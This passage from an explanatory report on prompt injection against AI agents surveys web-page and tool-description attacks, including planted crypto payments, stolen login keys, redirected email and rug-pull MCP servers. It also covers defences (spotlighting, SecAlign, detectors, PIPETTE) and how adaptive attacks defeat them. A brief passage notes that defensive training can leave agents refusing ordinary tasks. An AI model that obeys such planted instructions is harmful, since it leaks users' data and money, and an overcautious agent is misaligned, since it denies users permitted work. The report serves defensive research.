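Greater capability does not reliably protect a model either. Liu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to hijack, with a correlation of 0.63 between model size and attack score. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a similar trend, partly because weak models failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak trend in the opposite direction (a correlation of −0.31), but they tested so few models that this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult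 science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

Attackers in the competition could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while a stranger sending an email would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single planted text. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in most models, and reasoning seemed to help the one model they tested both ways. Some of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, although participants did not know which model they were attacking. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the rates do not describe those released since.

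### Injections on the open web

An injection on a public web page harms someone only if an agent reads the page, follows the injected instructions and does something damaging. Finding the instructions on a page shows only that somebody put them there. A successful test on an agent shows that the attack can work, but evidence of actual harm would have to come from real use, such as a user's agent logs or payment records.

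The security company Zscaler has evidence of planted pages and successful tests, but not of real victims. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found two campaigns on live websites. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages. They hid the instructions from people by placing them off-screen or in data meant for machines.

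One site posed as the documentation for a programming library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error and directed the payment to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the official site and rank it first.

Zscaler tested its own agent on both sites with 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model did so when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison. Developers could reduce this risk by giving an agent a verified address for any financial service it uses.

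Zscaler's figures do not show how common such pages are, because they cover only two campaigns. The result of 4 out of 26 also does not mean that 15% of agents in use would pay, because a few models account for most use and many agents have no access to money. Any payments into the attackers' wallet could have come from human programmers rather than agents, because the fake documentation tried to deceive both.

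## Plug-ins, tool servers and agent skills

A plug-in is a third-party component that gives a model tools or instructions. Connecting one puts an outsider's text into the prompt before the agent opens any email or web page, and many plug-ins also run the outsider's code.

OpenAI added plug-ins to ChatGPT in March 2023. Two months later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that used two of them. He asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page with a browsing plug-in. Instructions on the page led the model to fetch email from the user's account through the other plug-in and send a summary of it to a web server. Neither plug-in was malicious. OpenAI withdrew plug-ins in 2024, but agents still combine tools from different sources.

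### How a tool server connects to a model

Most agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP defines how a host, which is an application such as a coding assistant, exchanges messages with a tool server, which is a program that offers tools. The server can run on the user's computer or on someone else's. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of the software kits for MCP, though many of these are presumably automated.

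Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, sets out the exchange. Outside text can affect every step:

1. The host asks the server for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary prose and a definition of its parameters. The host puts these in the prompt, so the server's operator has already written part of what the model reads.
2. The user makes a request. The model chooses a tool and writes the values to send to it. Anything in the context can influence that choice, including the descriptions of other tools.
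3. The host sends the call and the server carries it out. A local server normally has the same access to the computer as the host. A remote one uses whatever access to online accounts the user has granted.
4. The server returns a result, which the host adds to the prompt. The result may include a stranger's words, such as the text of an email. Error messages take the same route, because the specification recommends showing them to the model so that it can correct its call.

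A malicious server may be able to attack the user's computer directly, without influencing the model. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a set of security tests for MCP, includes a flawed version of the connection program mcp-remote that lets a server run commands on the user's computer.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. The agent usually keeps only the skill's name and description in its prompt and reads the full instructions when a task seems to need them. The *MCP Best Practices* listing on ClawHub, a public skill marketplace, contains a description that includes when to use the skill and a single command that installs it.

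Malicious skills are harder to defend against than malicious emails in one respect. An agent can treat any instruction in an email as suspect, but users install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions. A malicious skill only has to include one harmful step among the useful ones.

### Instructions in a tool's description

Hosts often show the user only a tool's name or a short summary, while the model reads the full description. A server's operator can therefore hide instructions to the model in the full description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) named this attack tool poisoning and demonstrated it on Cursor, a popular coding agent.

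Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's full description instructed the model to first read a configuration file and a private login key, then pass their contents to the tool as an extra parameter. Cursor's agent followed these instructions and sent both to the malicious server. Cursor had asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog hid part of the input, including the key. Invariant Labs did not measure how often the attack worked.

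In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured attack success rates on a larger scale. They collected 353 tools from 45 real servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. They put the poisoned tool's description in the prompt alongside the real tools. An attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted, such as a file reader to open a private key, so the poisoned tool never had to run. The researchers scored the calls that models wrote, so the success rates include calls that users might have refused to approve.

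The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without step-by-step reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the planted text, but in 18.9% it called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted these calls as failures because they were less stealthy, though they could still harm the user.

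| What the description told the model to do | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Call a different tool when the user asks for this one | 36.7% |
| Call a different tool before a related action, such as creating a file | 26.7% |
| Change a value in a call to another tool, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |

Changing a value probably worked best because the call otherwise matched the user's request.

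Attacks written for tool results rarely work in tool descriptions. When Wang, Gao and colleagues moved such attacks into descriptions, the attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B, compared with 41.8% for attacks built for descriptions with reasoning switched on. A tool result is the latest text the model has read, while a description is one of many in the prompt, so an instruction in a description has to specify when it applies. A company that tests its agent only with hostile emails and web pages could therefore miss its vulnerability to attacks in tool descriptions.

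Reasoning made the Qwen3 models more vulnerable at all four sizes tested. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the attack success rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8%. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, by contrast, reasoning seemed to help the one model they tested both with and without it. Wang, Gao and colleagues also conclude that larger models are often more vulnerable, but the trend was uneven. With reasoning on, the rate was 27.1% at 14 billion parameters, 58.5% at 32 billion and 50.6% at 235 billion.

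The wording of the planted instruction also affected models differently. Marking it as important raised the average success rate by 2 percentage points, but reduced the rate for changed values against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 47.7% to 6.4%. The models in the benchmark are now old, and the researchers did not adapt their attacks to any defence, so the figures are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

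### Tools that change after approval

A server can replace its descriptions after installation, so a user who reads every description before installing it can still be attacked later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a test in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server gave a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The new description led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted server.

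A remote server's operator can make such a change at any time. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out that a local server usually changes only when the user installs an update. The user can then check the new version, but Schneider says few people do.

An update can also change a tool's code without changing its description. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported this in postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the service Postmark. The first 15 versions had worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line that secretly copied every message to an outside address. The package's author had no connection to the company that runs Postmark. This was ordinary malicious code rather than prompt injection, so a message would leak even if the agent chose the right tool and recipient.

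### One server's text and another server's tools

Tool descriptions from all connected servers go into the same prompt, so one server can influence how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. The tool's description included a requirement that all emails go to the attacker's address. When the user asked Cursor to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead.

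The user never asked for any addition, and the agent never called the malicious tool. A log that listed only tool names would have shown a normal call to the email server. The email server had permission to send email, so giving each server its own permissions would not have stopped the attack.

The danger from a server depends on what else the user has connected. A malicious calculator tool is fairly harmless alone, but when its description shares a prompt with those of an email tool or a file reader, it can cause the model to misuse them. Hosts could reduce the risk by showing the model only the tools it needs for the current task, although a poisoned tool might still be among them.

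Duplicate tool names can also cause problems. If two servers both offer a tool called "search", a host that confuses them could send private data to the wrong one. The Model Context Protocol recommends adding a server identifier to each tool's name, and warns that a server's self-reported name may not be unique. The NSA reports that some systems looked up tools by name in public registries, which let attackers load their own code in place of the intended tool.

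### Honest tools and the confused deputy

A legitimate server can also return malicious text, because servers often fetch what other people have written. The NSA describes a weakness in how users connected agents to the code-hosting site GitHub. Users gave the GitHub server blanket access to act for them in public and private repositories. In the demonstration behind this warning, an attacker posted an issue, a kind of bug report, in a public repository. The agent read the issue and copied information from the user's private repositories into the public one.

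The GitHub server worked as designed. The attacker could not read the private repositories, but the agent could, and it used that access on the attacker's behalf. This makes the agent a confused deputy. Willison considers language models especially vulnerable to this problem because they tend to trust any sufficiently convincing text.

Servers can be confused deputies too, without anyone deceiving a model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an intermediary server that connects many applications to an outside service. Suppose the service stores files, and the intermediary always identifies itself to the service with the same ID:

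1. A user lets the intermediary access their files. The storage service saves a cookie in the user's browser to record this consent.
2. An attacker registers their own application with the intermediary and sends the user a link that requests access.
3. The user clicks the link. The storage service sees the cookie and the intermediary's familiar ID, so it doesn't ask for consent again.
4. The intermediary sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then use the storage service as the victim.

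To prevent this, the intermediary must ask the user to approve each application separately before contacting the storage service. It must also check that the address receiving the code exactly matches the one the application registered.

According to Schneider, a broader weakness is that an MCP request does not automatically identify the user who made it. A server with extensive access may therefore act on a request without verifying that the user is entitled to the result. Forkast News reports that the security company Trend Micro found 492 servers on open networks with no authentication or encryption, exposing 1,402 tools.

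### Counting malicious skills

In February 2026, two security companies published audits of skill marketplaces. Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh.

| Audit | What it counted | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Skills it judged malicious | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
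| Snyk | Skills with at least one critical security problem | 534 of 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Snyk | Skills that human reviewers confirmed as malicious | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |

Snyk's 13.4% doesn't measure the share of attackers, because the critical problems it counts include exposed passwords and keys, which an honest but careless author might leave in a skill. Koi linked 335 of its 341 malicious skills to a single campaign. Many of them told the user to install password-stealing malware presented as a required program. Without that campaign, Koi's share of malicious skills would fall from 11.9% to about 0.2%. The 11.9% therefore mostly reflects how many skills one group had uploaded, and another group could change it quickly.

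The apparent risk depends heavily on the definition of a malicious skill. Someone who installs five skills at random has about a 47% chance of getting at least one malicious skill based on Koi's share, or 9% based on Snyk's confirmed cases. Users do not choose at random, and neither figure measures how many people installed the malicious skills. Popular skills may receive more scrutiny, but attackers also have the most reason to imitate them.

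### What marketplace review can catch

At the time of Koi's audit, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. The marketplace later began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. This helps block known malicious programs, but a skill can link to a program hosted elsewhere, which the attacker can replace after the review. A skill can also include a harmful instruction in plain English, with no malicious code for a virus scanner to detect.

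The official MCP registry verifies that publishers control the names they publish under but leaves security scanning mainly to others. Checking names can stop a stranger from posing as a well-known company, but not a dishonest publisher from releasing a malicious server under their own name. A server that was harmless at review can also become harmful later, as postmark-mcp did.

Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest scanning tool descriptions for suspicious commands before the model reads them. But legitimate descriptions also contain instructions. The ClawHub listing, for example, includes an instruction to use its skill when building or reviewing MCP servers. A filter that removed every such sentence would make tools much harder for the model to use. A filter could instead look for references to private keys or to other servers' tools, but attackers could reword their instructions to avoid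 it.

### Pinned versions and signed descriptions

Invariant Labs recommends pinning, which means fixing a server and its tools at the version the user approved. When the user approves the tools, the host stores a hash of their descriptions and parameters. If the hash is different when the host next fetches the list, the host blocks the tools until someone reviews the change. This would catch the rug pull in the WhatsApp test if the host checked the hash before passing the new description to the model. It would not catch a description that was poisoned from the start, a legitimate tool that returned a malicious email, or a change to a server's code.

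A user can also pin a local server to a specific version. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to an earlier version would not have received the malicious update. But pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review each new version and decide when to install it. NSA warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, and fixes for those servers may never arrive.

Users cannot pin the code of a remote server because they have no copy of it. The server can keep sending the same description while doing something different with the data. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) includes among its mitigations remote attestation, which lets a server prove which software it is running. The user would still need someone to examine that software, but the operator could no longer replace it unnoticed.

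Signed descriptions, like signed models, protect against tampering by a marketplace or an intermediary, but not against a malicious publisher. The NSA also recommends signing individual MCP messages and giving them an expiry time, so that an attacker cannot alter a message or resend an old one.

### Renewed approval and narrow access

Asking the user to approve a tool again after its description changes is useful only if the host shows what changed. Invariant Labs' attack on Cursor got past a confirmation dialog because the dialog hid the stolen key. Showing the complete old and new descriptions would be better, but most users will not read long technical text after every update. A host could highlight the changed sentences and save its strongest warnings for new access to private files, email or money.

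Narrow access tokens limit the damage even when every other check fails. A token is a credential that lets a server act on a user's account, and its scopes are the actions it permits. If the GitHub server had held a token for only the public repository, it could not have read the private ones, whatever the agent requested. Narrow scopes are the most dependable of these defences because they do not rely on anyone recognising an attack.

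Narrowly scoped access tokens cannot prevent misuse of access that the task needs. An email tool must be able to send messages, so it can also send one to an attacker. Preventing that requires control over where data may go.

The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with low-risk scopes and requesting more when a task requires them. But if a server does not specify which scopes it needs, the standard procedure is for the client (the part of the host that talks to the server) to request every scope the server lists. The user may then see a long consent page and approve far more access than necessary. The host could refuse such requests or let the user remove scopes, though some tools might then stop working.

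### What the specification requires

The July 2026 version of MCP distinguishes requirements from recommendations. Together with the official security guidance, it assigns responsibility as follows:

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| A person can refuse a tool call | Recommended |
| The host shows the full input before a call | Recommended |
| The host checks results before the model reads them | Recommended |
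| The host distrusts annotations from untrusted servers | Required |
| The user approves a changed description again | No rule in *Tools* |
| The host shows the exact command before a one-click local installation | Required |
| Local servers run in a sandbox | Recommended |
| Servers reject access tokens issued for other services | Required |

The rule about annotations covers only annotations, which are optional labels for a tool's behaviour. The specification lists them separately from the tool's description, where Invariant Labs hid its instructions. A host can therefore follow the rule and still pass a poisoned description to the model.

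Servers must also sanitise their results and must not change their tool lists as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. These rules help honest developers avoid mistakes, but a malicious server can break them. Servers may still change their lists for other reasons. The specification recommends, but does not require, that servers with a notification feature announce these changes. The notice prompts the host to fetch the new list, not to ask the user about it.

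The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lists several improvements to login security in the July release, including checks on which authorisation server issued a response. These make it harder to steal access to an account but do not affect what instructions a tool description can contain. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, the release shifts important security responsibilities to developers and platform operators. A host can comply with the specification whether it blocks a changed tool description or passes it straight to the model.

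## Training and filtering a model against injected instructions

Once planted text from an email, a web page or a tool description is in the prompt, the outcome depends on whether the model follows it. To keep the model from doing so, developers mark outside text so the model can recognise it, train the model to prioritise some sources over others, or screen text with a separate program before the model reads it. These defences often stop attacks that their designers have already seen, but they do much worse against an attacker who keeps revising the text.

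### Marking outside text

Marking outside text is the easiest defence to add because it leaves the model unchanged. In spotlighting, the software puts delimiters (special strings) around each email, page or tool result, and the developer tells the model to treat anything inside them as data. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the last instruction the model reads comes from the user.

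*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting and sandwiching on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using five kinds of pre-written attack in AgentDojo's simulated applications. The attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time with no defence, 29.1% with spotlighting and 17.1% with sandwiching. When the planted text imitated the model's own role markers, spotlighting made almost no difference (45.7%, against 46.2% without it). The model may follow an instruction inside the delimiters even when they are intact.

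### Training the model to rank sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Real operating systems give programs different levels of access, and the paper proposes training models to rank instructions in the same way. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this was the first training-based response to prompt injection. The 2024 paper used three levels of privilege and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between them. The 2026 paper extends the ranking to five levels.

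Training on ordinary conversations also makes models give more weight to the system prompt, so *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labelling of messages as a security requirement. If an application puts a stranger's email in a message labelled as the user's, the training makes the model more likely to follow instructions in the email.

*SecAlign* (2024) treats the defence as a form of preference training:

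1. Take an ordinary training example, made up of an instruction and some data.
2. Insert a second instruction into the data. Call the resulting input x.
3. Pair x with two answers: y₁, which follows the original instruction, and y₂, which follows the inserted one.
4. Use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make y₁ more likely and y₂ less likely.

In its standard form, DPO minimises

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))]),

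where π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy from before training, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes between them. The loss falls as the model moves towards y₁ and away from y₂. No human has to rate the answers, because the answer to the original instruction is always the better one.

SecAlign also puts delimiters around the data and filters out imitation delimiters. *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on breaking such defences, reports that SecAlign originally reduced the success rate of both hand-written and strong computer-optimised attacks to about 0%.

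### Screening text with a detector

A detector scores each document before the agent reads it. If the score is above a threshold, the software discards the document or alerts someone. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks.

Other detectors test how the document affects a model. DataSentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the document. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the document instead. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to an instruction in the document.

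As with scans for backdoored models, most alerts can be false when real attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one document in 10,000 is hostile. Among a million documents:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, about 1%, are correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A company could have staff review about a hundred alerts for each real attack, or let the software discard everything it flags and lose 1% of its harmless documents.

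Discarding a document also removes the information the user wanted from it. In the test with imitated role markers, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B to 0.24%, but the agent completed the user's task only 16.2% of the time, compared with 31.9% without a defence. An attacker could add suspicious text to a shared document just to stop the agent from reading it.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

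In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence.

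Their automated attacks optimised the wording of the planted text. In the search attack, a language model proposed several versions, the researchers ran them against the defended system, and a second model scored how close each came to causing the attacker's chosen action. The first model then revised the more promising versions. When the defence was a detector, the first model also received the detector's confidence score. Another attack used reinforcement learning to update the attacking model's weights.

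The table shows results for defences added to Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with up to 800 queries each. The fixed attack was a standard one supplied with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
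| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Defences that rely on training did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign for a 70-billion-parameter model, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, an earlier defence that fine-tunes a model on injected examples, failed in every case tested. So did DataSentinel, whose developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Of the two jailbreak defences, attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model.

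Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants. Both people and the search program attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the program succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. This comparison favours the participants as a group, because many people worked on each scenario and the program had only one run.

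These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email might lack, such as hundreds of attempts and sometimes access to the detector's score. But an attacker who can buy the same product could practise on it, and the search usually needed few attempts. Against Meta SecAlign, the median successful search took 37 queries. A fixed test can also overstate a model's resistance. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted AgentDojo's standard attack every time, but the search attack succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios.

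The two studies found different effects of PIGuard on ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues found that it nearly halved the share of these tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, while He and colleagues found no loss on Qwen3-4B when there was no attack. Different thresholds or ways of connecting the detector to the agent might explain the difference, so a company should measure the effect in its own product.

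Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training against attacks gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept optimising the attacks during training. *SecPO* (2026) applies this approach to prompt injection. For each batch of training examples, one language model proposes several injections, and another scores how well they work on the current version of the model being trained. The best injections go into the next round of revisions. The model being trained then learns from the strongest attacks. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors, so the method is affordable for a small model.

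### Why more training attacks can give weaker protection

Developers often run an automated attacker against a model, save the attacks that work and train the model to resist them. He et al. tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks protects models better. They used two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on the results, either by supervised fine-tuning on correct actions or by reinforcement learning that rewarded completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

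They tested each trained model on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that were not in the training data. The last two columns show how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

| Model and training | Attacks collected by RL-Hammer | Attacks collected by PISmith | Hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Hijacked after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
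| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith found more attacks, but training on them gave weaker protection in three of the four comparisons. Only the first gap is large, and the others are one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates apply to known weak spots. The experiment is better evidence that training on extra attacks can fail to help than that it does harm.

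He and colleagues suggest that the collections contained many versions of the same few methods. An attack program is rewarded for succeeding, so it tends to reuse methods that work. Both programs also encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of rewordings of one method may protect a model from that method and leave it open to others.

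To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They grouped the descriptions into recurring methods, and a model then rated how fully these methods explained a separate set of attacks, with a score E from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. He and colleagues then built their own attack program with an extra reward,

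r = S · (1 − E),

where S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and E measures how well the methods already found explain the new attack. A successful attack that uses a new method therefore earns more than a rewording of an old one.

The new program's score on the separate attacks reached about 0.60. After training on its collection, Qwen3-4B lost 8 of the 40 tasks with reinforcement learning and 1 with fine-tuning, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 4 with reinforcement learning and 2 with fine-tuning. The new program had collected the most attacks for both models, so a large collection is not harmful in itself, and its size may account for part of the improvement. He and colleagues have not checked the model's ratings against human judgement, and they don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause.

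Training can also make an agent too cautious. Fine-tuning on the RL-Hammer or PISmith collections reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to about 16%. A reward for the whole run gives the model little information about which step went wrong. PIPETTE, the researchers' complete method, therefore also scores each token y the model writes:

r(y) = log [p(y | instruction to ignore the injection) / p(y | instruction to follow it)].

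The score is positive for tokens that are more likely when the model is explicitly told to ignore the planted text. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before acting, whether the text contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% originally.

He and colleagues then gave two adaptive attacks about 250 attempts per task on three models. After PIPETTE training, the attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The largest improvement was on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which already had instruction hierarchy training. The stronger attack's success rate against that model fell from 92.5% to 10%.

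A stronger attacker might do much better, because the program that wrote these attacks used a model with only 4 billion parameters. In the same test, the stronger of these attacks succeeded only 12.5% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write their attacks, succeeded 96% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version. Even without any defence, the 8-billion-parameter model was hijacked only 17.5% of the time, perhaps because it often failed at the attacker's task.

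### Results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models

Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table combines Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 5 with a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 4 Argon. Rates from different tests are not directly comparable, because the attacks, the goals and the number of attempts differ.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | Attack success |
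|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not specified | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not specified | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | Not specified | Off | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not specified | On | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind's 100 scenarios | 150 | Off | 13% |
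| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind's 100 scenarios | Up to 320 | Off | 34% |

According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the Gray Swan benchmark used 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a comparison published by Anthropic, a competitor. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that the browser test's safeguards scan incoming text for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions. The 0% result therefore applies to the whole product, not the model alone.

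Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. These results do not cover Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* lists as released on 9 November 2026.

For the Gemini tests, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 AI agents that shared notes as they searched for attacks. The attacks tried to make the model take harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. Because these actions weren't dangerous, the model had to recognise that the user hadn't asked for them. The 34% therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker could cause serious harm.

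Kurakin and colleagues also report that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. A model can thus resist nearly all of an existing collection of attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Results also depended heavily on the strength of the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted for 150 queries in all 100 scenarios when Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, whereas the 13% and 34% rates came from using Argon to attack itself. When Argon attacked Flash and could save methods that had worked in earlier scenarios, the share of scenarios in which Flash resisted for 150 queries fell from 35% to 5%.

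### How small risks add up

By the formula for repeated tries, a 1% success rate per attempt becomes, over 100 independent attempts,

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Repeated injection attempts are often not independent. If each attempt against Claude Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, but the measured rate was 2.0%. This suggests that some scenarios were more vulnerable than others, so repeated attempts often failed against the same scenarios.

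The adaptive attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded more often than the formula predicts. If 150 queries succeed in 13% of scenarios, 320 queries would succeed in about 26% if attempts were independent. The agents reached 34%, although with only 100 scenarios some of this difference could be chance. Companies should therefore measure success over many adaptive attempts rather than calculate it from a single try.

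### Whether training can solve the problem

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection can be, because language models do not separate instructions from data as parameterised queries do. The agency advised developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged the same month that the problem may never be fully solved.

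*The Instruction Hierarchy* uses the same comparison to argue, more optimistically, that models can learn not to treat outside text as privileged. Training makes a model more likely to respect the distinction between privileged and outside text, but doesn't enforce it as a database does.

The best evidence for the optimistic view is that attackers' success rate over 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. An imperfect defence can also be useful, especially if an attacker must get past other safeguards too. The Decoder suggests that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browser agents, but this relies on the 0% result with outside safeguards switched on.

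Falling attack success rates cannot settle the dispute because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a test can fail to find a successful attack but cannot prove that none exists. Better models are also better at devising attacks, so Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should perhaps not rely only on training the model.

Even a model that could always identify who wrote each sentence would have to decide how to use outside information. A user who asks an agent to pay an invoice wants it to take the account number from the invoice. If an attacker has changed that number, the agent can send the money to the wrong account without obeying any instruction from the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues found that their strongest attacker was better at making its chosen action look like a necessary step in the user's task. Training has made many successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out,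 but no published result guarantees that a model will resist the next one. A 2% attack success rate might be acceptable for an agent that only summarises news, but not for one that can transfer money.

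## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A language model acts only by requesting tool calls, and the surrounding software can block a request regardless of what text led to it. Developers can therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow hostile instructions, and design the rest of the system to limit the damage.

### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

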